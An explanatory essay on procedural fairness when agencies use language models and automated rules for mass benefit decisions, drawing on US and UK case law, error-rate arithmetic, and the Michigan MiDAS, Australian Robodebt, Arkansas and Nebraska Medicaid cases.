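# Due process when language models triage mass administrative decisions about people

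## What due process asks of an agency, and where a language model enters

Due process is the procedure a state owes a person before or after it takes something from them, such as a benefit, a grant, a visa or a licence. Its main parts are notice, reasons, a chance to answer and an impartial decider. British law calls it procedural fairness. The idea developed around courts, where a judge hears one dispute at a time, but agencies now make most state decisions about people, in very large numbers and mostly on paper. In the last few years, some of those agencies have begun to use large language models (LLMs) in this work. These are programs trained on very large amounts of text that produce new text in reply to a prompt. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one.

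A case moves through most agencies in much the same way. A person files a claim or answers a questionnaire, or someone else sends in a report about them. Officials put together a file, decide the case from it, and write to the person. If the person disputes the decision, another official reviews it, and a court may review it after that.

A model can enter at any of these points. When claims or reports arrive, officials can use it for triage, a first reading that determines which cases get attention, which get a summary and of what kind, or which are marked for refusal. It can summarise a 300-page file in two pages, recommend an outcome, and draft the letter or appeal ruling for an official to sign. Only the recommendation looks like a formal part of the decision, but in practice the summary may matter just as much, because an official who works from it does not know what it left out.

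### Notice, reasons, a hearing and an impartial decider

The US Constitution forbids government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. The modern law on public benefits starts with the Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City residents on welfare had sued because officials were stopping their payments with no notice and no hearing. After they sued, the city adopted a procedure. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient still qualified had to discuss those doubts with the recipient. If a supervisor agreed that the person no longer qualified, the city sent a letter giving the reasons and allowing seven days to ask a higher official for a review, with a written statement in support. If that official also found the person ineligible, payments stopped at once. The recipient could still have a full hearing later, and would receive back pay if they won.

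The Court held that this was not enough, because the recipient never got to appear before the person who decided. It ruled that before payments stop, a recipient must get timely notice with detailed reasons and must be allowed to present evidence and arguments orally, question hostile witnesses, and bring a lawyer. The decider must be impartial, have taken no part in the determination under review, rely only on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing, and state the reasons for the decision.

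The majority required this much process, even though back pay was available afterwards, because a welfare recipient who wins in the end may have lost "the very means by which to live while he waits". The Court also doubted that a letter could replace a conversation, because most recipients lacked the schooling to write effectively and could not adjust a written statement to the official's apparent concerns. It did not think the caseworker could adequately present the recipient's side either, since the caseworker had usually gathered the facts against them. A model's summary of the caseworker's notes also gives the recipient's side second-hand.

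The city had argued that most people accept a termination without challenge, so acting first and holding hearings later saves a good deal of money and time. The Court accepted that hearings would cost something and that the state would probably never recover payments made to ineligible people in the meantime, but it thought the recipient's need outweighed this. Justice Black, dissenting, objected that the government would have to keep paying money it had never owed. They disagreed about whether it is worse to refuse or remove what a person has a right to, or to give them what they have no right to. Every procedure in this area reduces one of these mistakes by allowing more of the other.

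A right to dispute a decision also protects people only as far as they are able to use it. The majority quoted two welfare scholars who thought that few dependent people had the "security, awareness, tenacity, and ability" that an appeal requires. Contestability is the modern word for a person's practical ability to learn of a decision and its basis, dispute it and have it changed.

All of that depends on the person hearing about the matter. The standard for notice comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co* (1950). A bank had pooled 113 small trusts and asked a New York court to approve its accounts, which would end any beneficiary's right to complain of mismanagement during the period. The only notice of the proceeding was a newspaper advertisement that did not name the beneficiaries. The Court allowed this for people whose whereabouts the bank could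 not discover, but required at least a letter to those whose addresses the bank had on its books. It held that notice must be "reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances" to inform people, and not a "mere gesture".

In *Mullane*, the Court also explained that the right to be heard has little worth unless a person knows that a matter is pending and can choose "whether to appear or default, acquiesce or contest". Every agency has a default rule that sets the outcome when a person does not reply. Such a rule is fair enough if silence is a choice, but the agency's record looks the same whether the person agreed, moved house, was in hospital or could not understand the letter.

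Later courts have considered cases where officials knew that a letter had not been delivered. In *Jones v. Flowers* (2006), as FindLaw recounts, a state sent a man certified letters about unpaid property tax, got them back unclaimed, advertised in a newspaper and sold his house. The Supreme Court ruled for him, 5 to 3, holding that when a letter comes back, the state must take further reasonable steps if it can. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit applied the same rule to notices of removal (deportation) proceedings in *United States v. Leopoldo Rivera-Valdes*. The government asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling, and the justices declined on 1 June 2026 (Eakin, 2026, *Justices Won't Eye Burden Of Notice For Immigration Hearings*).

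### What more procedure is worth

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) kept *Goldberg* from leading to a hearing before every benefit cut in every programme, and it still sets the general due process test. Courts weigh three things: the private interest at stake; the risk that the present procedure will wrongly take it away, together with the probable value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

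The case is a good one to try the test on because it is ordinary. Eldridge had received disability insurance since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In March 1972 the state agency sent him a questionnaire. He answered that his condition had not improved and named his doctors. Officials got reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that they had tentatively found that his disability had ended. They gave reasons and invited more evidence. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence to decide. The agency confirmed its finding, and in July the Social Security Administration told him that payments would end that month. He could ask for reconsideration, then for a hearing, and then go to court. Instead he sued right away, arguing that he should get a hearing before his payments stopped.

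The Court reasoned that Eldridge's private interest was in receiving income while he appealed, since he would get full back pay if he won. The wait for a final decision after a hearing exceeded a year, and the Court called the likely hardship significant. But it judged the typical recipient less desperate than the plaintiffs in *Goldberg*, because disability insurance, unlike welfare, does not depend on financial need.

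On the risk of error, the Court thought that disability turned mostly on reports by medical specialists, who write clearly and have examined the patient, so talking to the decider would add little. Before payments stopped, a recipient already got the reasons and a summary of the evidence, could have a representative read the whole file, and could reply in writing. As for the government's interest, the Court expected nearly everyone to ask for a prior hearing if payments continued until it took place, and because the budget was limited, the cost might fall on other claimants. The Court also gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgment of the officials who ran the programme. Eldridge lost, with two justices dissenting. One of them, Justice Brennan, pointed out that after the payments stopped, the family's home was foreclosed on and their furniture repossessed, and that Eldridge, his wife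 and their children were sleeping in one bed.

Both sides also argued over how often the agency was wrong. Eldridge's supporters cited a reversal rate of 58.6% among reconsideration decisions that people had appealed. Reversals came to 12.2% of all denials, or 3.3% without those made quickly, at reconsideration. The Court put little weight on any of these figures, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal, so a reversal need not mean the first official had erred on the evidence then in the file. A simpler problem with all three figures is that they leave out mistakes nobody disputed.

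Suppose a language model condenses Eldridge's questionnaire, medical reports and letter into one page and recommends ending his payments, and an official signs. His interest is unchanged and the government saves more, but the risk of error changes. The Court's confidence rested on specialists' reports reaching the person who decides, and that person now has a one-page summary of them. If the summary describes his condition as "back strain" and leaves out his correction, his right to reply in writing has done him very little good. The agency could cheaply enclose the summary with the tentative letter it already sends and let him correct it. On the *Mathews* factors, this safeguard looks easy to justify, much easier than an oral hearing for everyone.

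British courts reach similar results without a constitutional clause. Judges developed the duty of fairness as common law, the body of rules built up through past rulings, and Parliament can narrow it by statute. The duty has long required that a person have a chance to answer the case against them and that the decider be free of bias. The usual modern starting point is *Doody*, a 1993 House of Lords decision about life prisoners who wanted to know why the Home Secretary had set their minimum terms as he had. Lord Mustill reasoned that the demands of fairness vary with context, that someone facing an adverse decision will very often have a right to make representations, and that they can seldom do so usefully without knowing the gist of the case they have to answer. English law has no general duty to give reasons, although judges found one for the prisoners in *Doody* and many statutes impose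 one. If an official worked from a model's summary, the gist of the case against a person may well be a sentence in that summary, which the person has never seen.

### Citron's objection and the human record

More than a decade before LLMs, Danielle Citron's law review article *Technological Due Process* (2008) gave the first thorough account of how computers affect these protections. It drew heavily on Colorado's benefits system, into which programmers put more than nine hundred incorrect rules between 2004 and 2007. These errors led to both wrongful denials and wrongful grants. Women with breast or cervical cancer lost Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, because of income limits that appeared in no law, while students who did not work the required hours received food stamps.

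Citron argued that notice and a hearing do not catch this sort of mistake. She imagined a woman of sixty who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Colorado's system does not class her as homeless, so she gets fewer food stamps. Perhaps the caseworker misunderstood the stay with the sister, or a programmer got the definition of homelessness wrong. The cause may even be a question the system put to caseworkers, with no basis in law, about whether the applicant was a "beggar". The system kept no record of its steps, so nobody could tell her the cause. She could ask for a hearing, but she would not know what to dispute, and the hearing officer would probably assume that the computer was right (the evidence on that tendency, automation bias, comes later).

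She also found a flaw in the *Mathews* balancing test. When courts judge one claimant at a time, hiring an expert to find a fault in the code will nearly always look too expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that the expert would charge $40,000 and one claimant stands to lose $3,000. A court weighing that single case will refuse to require the expert. But if the same fault has hit two thousand people, the expert costs $20 a head, and once a programmer has fixed the code, every later claimant benefits at almost no extra cost. Twentieth-century safeguards did not spread their costs this way, since a hearing for one suspended pupil costs about as much as a hearing for the next.

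She proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each step. Hearing officers would be taught that computers err, and would explain in writing any reliance on a computer's result. Agencies would publish the code and test each system on hypothetical cases with known answers, before launch and again whenever policy changes.

Citron was writing about explicit rules, so some of the remedies fit an LLM better than others. A Colorado programmer could have logged which rule applied to which claimant, but an LLM doesn't work from a list of rules that could be logged. Officials can prompt it for its reasons, but the answer is also generated text and may not match whatever produced the result. They can still keep the file, the prompt, the model version and the output, which is much better than having no record. The argument about costs also weakens somewhat, because rewording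 a prompt to fix one kind of mistake can change results in other cases, so each repair needs fresh testing. Of the remedies, testing on cases with known answers carries over best.

Citron anticipated the objection that officials are not very good at these decisions either. She acknowledged that keeping human discretion may only replace a programmer's distortions with an official's prejudice or whim, and even that a prejudiced official would harm one group more consistently than a coding mistake would. She proposed requiring officials to record their reasons too.

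Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has taken this reply furthest. His report *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, written for a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, lists human limits, starting with memory, fatigue and ageing. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), he and Alicia Lai argue that the procedures agencies already follow are also algorithms, carried out by humans. They conclude that the question is whether digital algorithms will work better than human ones, not whether they are perfect.

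They can find evidence in the older record. In *Goldberg*, officials conceded that they missed their own deadlines for hearings. Eldridge faced a wait of more than a year. Citron herself mentions the federal agency for job discrimination complaints, whose backlog grew from 6,133 charges in 1966 to 130,000 in 1977. For someone with no income, waiting fourteen months for a correct decision can do as much damage as a wrong decision.

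So software should be compared with human officials, and it is unreasonable to hold it to a standard that no benefits office ever met. But agencies also need evidence for that comparison. Coglianese and Lai want them to go case by case and adopt a tool only where it demonstrably improves on the status quo. To show that, an agency has to know how often its officials made each kind of mistake before, and how often the new arrangement makes each kind now. Most of what agencies know about their own mistakes comes from appeals and audits, which can be badly misleading.

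### One hundred thousand claims

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, 2% of them from ineligible people. It buys a tool that flags 95% of the ineligible claims and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The seller could fairly call this tool 95% accurate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Eligible | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,800 | 93,200 | 100,000 |

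Of the 6,800 flags, 4,900 (72%) are wrong. The cause is the low base rate, the share of ineligible people in the pool. Eligible claimants outnumber ineligible ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among the eligible produces more flags than a high success rate among the ineligible. If 20% of claims were ineligible, the same tool would be wrong in about 17% of its flags. With 2% ineligible, as here, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 1.9% of eligible people for more than half of its flags to be right.

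The tool can still be useful if a flag only means that an official opens the file and reads it properly. The agency then has 6,800 files to read instead of 100,000, and those files include nearly all the ineligible claims. The number of people wrongly refused depends on how well officials read them. If officials spot nine in ten of the wrong flags, 490 people are wrongly refused. If they spot half, the number is 2,450.

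If the agency refuses every flagged claim, it wrongly denies all 4,900 eligible people who were flagged. With the 100 ineligible claims that got through, that makes 5,000 mistakes, compared with 2,000 if it had approved every claim unread. The tool stops 1,900 wrongful grants but causes 4,900 wrongful denials, so the refusals are defensible only if paying one ineligible person is at least 2.6 times as bad as refusing one eligible person. Some people may hold that view about some programmes, but it is hard to hold about help with food or rent.

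Suppose that one in ten of the people wrongly refused appeals, that all of them win, and that nobody else appeals. The agency records 490 reversals against 6,800 refusals, which is 7%, and a manager could report in good faith that 93% of refusals stood. Of the 6,310 that stood, 4,410 were wrong, but the records don't distinguish them from the 1,900 that were right. Dividing reversals by all refusals treats everyone who did not appeal as correctly refused. The same dispute arose in *Mathews* over the figures 58.6%, 12.2% and 3.3%.

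The reversal rate also improves as appealing gets harder. If a longer form or a shorter deadline means that only one wrongly refused person in fifty appeals, the rate drops to 1.4%, though the quality of the decisions hasn't changed.

The 100 wrongful grants never show up in appeals, because the people who got the money have no reason to complain and nobody else received a letter. Agencies find these mistakes through payment audits, matching against other databases, tip-offs or newspaper stories. A wrongful grant costs the public money, while a wrongful denial may cost a household its rent and comes to light mainly if that household has the time and nerve to contest it. These differences in the cost, visibility and correction of the two errors are called error asymmetry.

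The asymmetry affects what officials do next. If auditors find the 100 missed claims, the agency might tighten the tool so that it flags 99% of ineligible claims and wrongly flags 10% of eligible ones. Missed claims would fall from 100 to 20, but wrongful refusals would double to 9,800. With one in ten still appealing, the reversal rate would rise only from 7% to 8%, so the change would look like a success to the manager. Citron described the same problem with the US "No Fly" list. Officials will study the software if a terrorist gets on a plane, but probably not if it picks out a four-year-old. She wrote that correcting only one type of error "tends to systematize bias".

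An agency could find the true figure without waiting for appeals by giving a random sample of 200 of the 6,800 refusals to experienced officials who have not seen the flags. If those officials decided correctly, they would reverse about 144 of the 200.

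## When no reply counted against people: Michigan, Australia and Arkansas

Michigan's fraud checks on unemployment benefits, Australia's Robodebt scheme and Arkansas's work reports for Medicaid relied on database comparisons and fixed rules, not language models. They are still the best measured evidence on default rules because officials, courts or researchers later tried to establish whether the people who had not replied had done anything wrong, which agencies rarely do.

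### A questionnaire in an unused account

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency moved its claims onto MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. The program compared each claimant's report with the employer's and flagged any case where they differed. Steve Gray, who ran a law clinic for unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that fraud cases had jumped at about the time MiDAS arrived.

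A mismatch could have many innocent causes. Employers reported wages quarterly and claimants reported earnings weekly, and MiDAS often spread the quarter's wages evenly over its thirteen weeks. Someone who worked through January, lost the job and claimed benefits in February and March would then appear to have earned wages in every week they claimed. Some of the data may also have been wrong. According to Government Technology, officials would neither confirm nor deny problems converting records from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe.

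After MiDAS flagged a case, the rest of the process could run without anyone at the agency reviewing it. The program sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information to get benefits. It often went to the online account they had used to claim, which many no longer checked because they were back at work. Claimants had ten days to reply. If they didn't, or if their answers fitted certain patterns, the program recorded that they had lied and issued a finding of fraud, which might go to the same unused account. They then had thirty days to appeal, after which the agency could collect from their wages and tax refunds.

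The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. If the program flagged a person as overpaid by $1,000, that person would owe $5,000 before interest. In 2014 the agency established over 26,000 cases of fraud, more than five times the yearly average.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 53,633 cases were flagged between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings and upheld fewer than 1,500. The other 20,965, or 93%, had involved no fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The agency then turned to cases in which the computer had picked out the person but staff had played some part. It counted about 28,000 of these in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*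 (2017). It had stopped making automatic findings in August 2015.

WKAR reported in 2017 that, by the end of its review, the agency had examined more than 62,000 cases and reversed about 44,000, or 70%. The journalist Stephanie Wykstra reported in *Undark* in 2020 that 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the program alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 findings with some human involvement. The agency did not randomly assign cases to the two groups, so some of the difference in error rates may come from the cases themselves rather than from human involvement.

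None of the people in that review had appealed, so an agency that judged its accuracy by appeals would have counted all 44,000 findings as correct. Some people whose findings were reversed still owed money because they had made honest mistakes and received too much, but most of the fraud accusations were false.

The agency also had little financial reason to follow up with people who didn't reply. Its penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service. Not all of that money came from false findings. The state eventually refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people. In January 2017 a federal judge approved an agreement that halted collection until staff had reviewed each case and sent the claimant a new notice (Associated Press, 2017).

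Compensation took longer. Grant Bauserman, the lead plaintiff in the main state lawsuit, had replied to his questionnaire. According to the appeal ruling on FindLaw, both he and his former employer told the agency that he had not worked there while on benefits. The agency found fraud anyway and took his tax refunds, though it later withdrew the finding and returned the money. He sued in 2015 for a violation of due process under the state constitution. The agency argued that he had sued too late and that the constitution gave no right to damages. One ruling rejected the first argument, and the Michigan Supreme Court later rejected the second in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). According to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan*, the court held that people can recover money for a constitutional wrong unless the constitution gives enforcement to another branch of government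 or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement in October 2022.

### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia did something similar to far more people. From 2015 its Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, compared the income people reported each fortnight with the yearly totals employers gave the tax office. Officials had made such comparisons for years, but they had investigated mismatches themselves, often by getting payroll records from the employer. Under the new scheme, which the public soon named Robodebt, the department asked the person to explain the mismatch instead. If the person did not supply fortnightly figures, a program filled them in by dividing the yearly total evenly across the fortnights.

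In a simplified example, a casual worker can claim a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. From July to December she has no shifts, reports this truthfully and receives the full A$500 for thirteen fortnights. In January she finds steady shifts at A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. She earns A$26,000 for the year and owes nothing. But when that total is averaged over 26 fortnights, she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each one, including the thirteen when she had no work. At that income the benefit would have been only A$50, so the program finds that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the thirteen fortnights she claimed and raises a debt of A$5,850. Real debts often carried a 10% recovery fee, which would bring hers to A$6,435.

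Averaging sometimes gives the right total. If she had earned A$400 in one fortnight and A$800 in the next, her benefit would have been A$350 and then A$150, or A$500 in all. Averaging her earnings to A$600 a fortnight gives A$250 twice, which is the same total. The method works when earnings stay within the range where each extra dollar reduces the benefit at the same rate, but it fails for people who move between no work and enough work to come off benefits, and benefit offices exist largely to serve such people.

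People who did not answer got the averaged debt, as did many who answered but could not find payslips, sometimes from five or six years before. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the department's first letters did not give the number of its dedicated helpline. People who had left benefits years earlier often no longer lived at the address on file. The department then took the money out of current benefits or tax refunds, or passed the debt to private collectors. Early in 2017 officials said that about one letter in five led to no debt once the person had explained, and offered this as a sign that the scheme worked. The figure was worrying, because some of the people who never wrote back must have had the same innocent explanations, and they got debts.

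Deanna Amato learned of her alleged debt when the government took her tax refund, because the letters had gone to an old address. She sued with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, and in November 2019 the government conceded that averaged income could not establish that she owed anything. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard first appeals, had ruled the same way in 2017. The department neither appealed against his rulings nor changed its practice. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people whose debts were based on averaged income could not learn of his rulings.

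When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Murphy recorded that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These totals count every debt based on averaging, because none of those debts had a lawful basis. Nobody worked out afterwards how much each person had actually been overpaid, so Michigan's case-by-case review comes closer to a true error rate.

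The Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with social security law, but the scheme went ahead without a change to that law. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. It calculated that the scheme had cost about A$565 million more than it saved. The 2021 settlement included A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025, after the Commission's evidence prompted a new claim, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

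### Eighty hours a month in Arkansas

Michigan and Australia were trying to recover money they had already paid, while Arkansas applied a default rule to health insurance people were still using. From June 2018 the state required some adults on Medicaid to show 80 hours a month of work, study, volunteering or similar activity unless they were exempt. The requirement first applied to people aged 30 to 49. They had to report every month, at first only through a website that shut down each night from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. Anyone who missed three months in a year lost coverage and could not get it back until the following January.

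About 18,000 people, roughly a quarter of those subject to the rule, lost coverage before the end of the year. Almost everyone the state counted as non-compliant had reported no activity at all. In March 2019 a federal judge stopped the programme, ruling that federal officials had approved it without properly considering how many people would lose coverage.

By then, Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019) had surveyed a total of 5,955 low-income adults by telephone in 2016 and late 2018 for *Medicaid Work Requirements*. Because the rule was phased in, they could compare Arkansans aged 30 to 49 with younger and older Arkansans whom it did not yet cover, and with people of the same ages in Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas.

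The share of Arkansans aged 30 to 49 without insurance rose from 10.5% to 14.5%, about seven points more than expected from the comparison groups. Employment fell from 42.4% to 38.9%, which was not significantly different from the change elsewhere. More than 95% of the people the policy targeted either already met the requirement or should have been exempt.

These figures imply that of every 100 people subject to the rule, about 25 lost coverage, and fewer than five were neither active enough nor exempt. Even if all five were among the 25, the state was wrong about at least 20 of the 25, or 80%. This estimate is rough because it relies on what people told interviewers about their own hours and health, and a telephone survey misses some of the people who are hardest to reach. But the survey would have to be very wrong for the rule to have been accurate.

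Only around 2,000 of the 18,000 came back when the lockout ended in January 2019, and the governor suggested that the others had found work or other insurance. Some surely had, but the uninsured rate rose and employment did not, which suggests that most had not. When Sommers and colleagues surveyed again in 2019, coverage had largely recovered after the court's order. Of the people in their target age group who had lost Medicaid, about half reported serious trouble with medical debt, and more than half had delayed care because of the cost.

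### Why people do not reply

The evidence suggests that whether people replied depended mostly on how the agency contacted them and how they had to respond, though officials in all three places treated silence as evidence about the person's conduct. A third of the people whom Sommers and colleagues asked about the Arkansas rule had heard nothing of it, and 44% were unsure whether it applied to them. Many lacked the internet connection they needed to use the website. Most of the Michigan questionnaires and many of the Australian letters concerned payments that had ended long before, so any that arrived reached people who no longer had dealings with the agency.

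Some people know that they must answer, mean to, and still fail. Homonoff and Somerville (2021), in *Program Recertification Costs*, measured this in San Francisco, where the county assigned food stamp recipients effectively at random to an interview date in the month their benefits came up for renewal. A late date left less time to reschedule a missed interview or find a document. People with the latest dates were roughly a fifth less likely to renew than people with the earliest. The two groups did not otherwise differ, so the gap came from having less time to fix a problem, not from having less need.

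An agency can often tell that a message has not arrived, as Arkansas could in *Jones v. Flowers* when its tax letters went unclaimed. Gary Jones bought a house in Little Rock in 1967 and moved out in 1993, when he and his wife separated. The mortgage company paid the property tax until he paid off the loan, and after that nobody did. The state's letters needed a signature, and no one was home to sign. The state sold the house for about $21,000, roughly a quarter of its value. Jones found out when the buyer tried to evict his daughter, who was living there.

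Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that nobody who really wanted to reach Jones would have done nothing when the letter came back. He compared the state to an official who watches the postman drop a stack of letters down a storm drain and decides not to send them again. The state could have tried ordinary post, which needs no signature, or put a notice on the door. It did not have to look up Jones's new address in the phone book. Justice Thomas, in dissent, thought courts should judge a method of notice as of the time the state uses it. He argued that if what the state learns later can make a proper notice improper, the duty has no clear end.

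The majority's reasoning in *Jones* fits online accounts very well. An agency that posts a questionnaire to an online account can usually see whether anyone has logged in, and a message still unopened after ten days is at least as informative as a returned envelope. A second letter by ordinary post would have cost Michigan less than a dollar, while the penalty was several thousand. But *Jones* rests on what the state knew, which gives agencies an incentive not to check their login records. An agency that never checks can say it did not know the message was unopened, which puts it in a better legal position than one that does.

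### The case for counting silence

Agencies need some default rules for people who do not reply. People on benefits die, move to another state or get a job, and many of them do not tell anyone. If payments continued whenever someone did not reply, an agency would keep paying everyone it had lost touch with. Benefits offices don't have the staff to phone each of them. Civil courts also give judgment against defendants who do not respond, and in 2025 US federal workers faced a threat that their silence would count as resignation.

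The risk of fraud is also an argument for counting silence against people. If failing to reply had no consequences, people with something to hide would not reply. An honest person who is falsely accused has good reason to correct the accusation, so officials may fairly draw some conclusion from silence. *Mullane* treated silence as a choice, provided that the person knew about the matter.

How strongly a missing reply suggests fraud depends on how often honest people also fail to reply. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency writes to 1,000 people whose records do not match, and that 100 of them have committed fraud. Of those 100, 80 don't answer. If the questionnaire goes to unused accounts, perhaps 70% of the 900 honest people don't answer either, so 630 of the 710 silent people, or 89%, are honest. Now suppose that the agency writes, telephones and sends a text message, and only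 5% of the honest people fail to answer. The silent group is then 45 honest people and the same 80 who committed fraud, so 64% of it has committed fraud. Silence is stronger evidence in the second case only because the agency gave better notice, and more than a third of the silent people are still innocent.

Michigan's 93% and the 80% estimate for Arkansas look like the first of those cases. The argument from fraud would require the second. It would also require more than a missing reply, which might justify suspending a payment but can't show that somebody lied on purpose.

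The argument from cost is stronger for payments that are still going out. Each month of waiting costs the agency another payment, and most people who want the money will get in touch soon after it stops. Suspending a payment, and restoring it in full once the person replies, therefore limits the harm to both sides. This works less well for health insurance, because restored coverage does not bring back a cancelled appointment. The argument hardly applies to Michigan and Australia, which were reclaiming old money from people who no longer received payments. Waiting another month, or trying to contact people a second and third time, would have cost the two governments very little. Although they had the weakest case for a fast default, they adopted the harshest ones, and in Australia the expected savings did not materialise.

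### The national Medicaid rule

Congress has since imposed a similar requirement nationally. The 2025 budget law requires 43 states to make most adults in the expanded part of Medicaid show 80 hours a month of work or similar activity, starting by January 2027. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, summarised the details in *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026). People can also qualify by earning $580 a month. Those exempt include parents of children under 14, people in drug treatment and people who are "medically frail".

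The consequences of a missing report are milder than they were in Arkansas. The state must first look for proof in data it can already get, such as wage records. If it can't verify that someone complies, it sends a notice, and the person has 30 calendar days to show 80 hours or an exemption. After that the state can refuse the application or end the coverage. There is no lockout, and the person may reapply at any time. CMS still projects that 15% of enrollees will lose coverage, nine percentage points for not meeting the requirement and six because of paperwork, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

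On 13 November 2026 the administration let states choose to wait until July 2027 before dropping anyone. They have until 11 December to decide, according to *It’s the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz, 2026). Democrats, who won majorities in Congress in November, have promised to repeal the changes, but the president could veto a repeal.

Nebraska applied the Medicaid work requirement early, to new applicants from 1 May 2026 and to existing enrollees from 1 July. Its governor said it would help people become self-sufficient, and Republicans have presented it as a way to find waste and fraud (The Washington Times, 2026). The requirement covered about 70,000 people, and the state expected to use its databases to clear roughly 72% of them without asking them for anything, a spokesman told KFF Health News (*Trump's Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska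 to Much Dismay*). All 70,000 were supposed to get a letter. About half did not get a text message, and fewer than 15% got an email, according to Families USA's *Nebraska's Rushed Implementation of Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements*.

The state calls the result a success. It told reporters for Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) that 93% of existing enrollees had kept their coverage and that 86% of affected applicants had met the requirement or qualified for an exclusion. Data matching clearly helped. But the 93% doesn't measure whether the state was right about the other 7%. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) found in the state's own figures that 92% of the people who lost coverage at renewal lost it because they had not provided information the state asked for. By the end of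 September, the state had refused or dropped at least 1,090 people. Another 4,434 applicants had failed to enrol for "any other reason", a category the state had not explained.

Even before the new rule, in September 2025, 53% of the people leaving Medicaid in Nebraska lost it because they had not completed the renewal process, according to KFF's *A Closer Look at Nebraska*. Some people may also not reply because they know they don't qualify. The 92% is therefore not an error rate and is not comparable to Michigan's 93%. Nebraska could estimate the error rate cheaply by telephoning a random sample of the people it dropped.

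Such a call might have found Eli McCreary of Omaha. He was 64, had diabetes and lung disease, had left a drug treatment programme in March, and in June learned that he had kidney cancer. Then a hospital rang to say that he no longer had insurance. He told Fortune's reporters that when he called for help, a representative said he had not fulfilled his work requirement. He cancelled a scan and put off seeing a specialist by a month. On those facts he looks like a clear case of medical frailty, which no wage database would have shown.

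*An Early Look at Policy Decisions* (Tolbert, Diana and colleagues, 2026), a survey of state officials conducted between January and March, found that six states planned to use AI: Arkansas, California, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Oklahoma. Five of them would use it to process documents, and 21 other states had not decided. Two states would use it to search medical claims for diagnosis codes that indicate frailty. More than fifteen companies, including Google and Deloitte, have agreed to work with CMS on the rollout of the Medicaid work requirement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech, Financial Firms Sign On to Build Medicaid Work Requirement* (2026).

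New Mexico has given the most detail. Since March 2026 it has had one system that scans and identifies timesheets, college enrolment papers and volunteering forms, and another that writes case comments for staff. Officials call both AI but have not described them as language models, though writing comments is the kind of thing language models do. Paula Morgan, the agency's chief information officer, told Searchlight New Mexico for *New Mexico will use AI to implement Medicaid work requirements* that caseworkers make every decision. Maryland's policy also rules out automated decisions without human input, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle's *State Eyes AI for Benefits Efficiency* (2026).

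Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy, health policy researchers at Stanford, think language models suit part of this work. In an article described in Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout—If Deployed Carefully* (2026), they argue that the models are good at extracting particular facts from a scanned payslip or a clinician's handwritten notes, and can pass doubtful cases to staff. Judging whether someone is medically frail is riskier. They would have software approve people automatically and leave the harder files to humans, so most of the software's mistakes would be wrongful approvals. But states also face federal enforcement if they keep ineligible people enrolled, and Mello and Nagireddy expect that states will have to choose which error to guard against. Officials in the survey by Tolbert and colleagues already said that the threat of penalties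 might make them more cautious about the data they accept.

A tool that reads documents doesn't help people who send none, and if it misreads a document, the person who sent it can end up recorded as not having replied. Suppose a man sends in a payslip for $300 that covers two weeks, and a model records $300 as his pay for the month. His real monthly pay is about $650, above the $580 threshold, but the state now can't verify that he complies, so it sends him the 30-day notice. He assumes the state sent the notice before his payslip arrived, and does nothing. A month later the record shows that he was asked for proof and gave none. The simplest protection is for the notice to state what the agency read, "your payslip shows $300 for the month", so that he can see the mistake.

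Michigan, where MiDAS ran, now uses an AI case-reading tool on food aid applications. According to the Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), a state official said the tool lets the department "target the ones that are most likely for fraud", and reporters asked whether applicants knew that AI was reading their cases.

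## The 2025 email asking US federal workers to list their week's work

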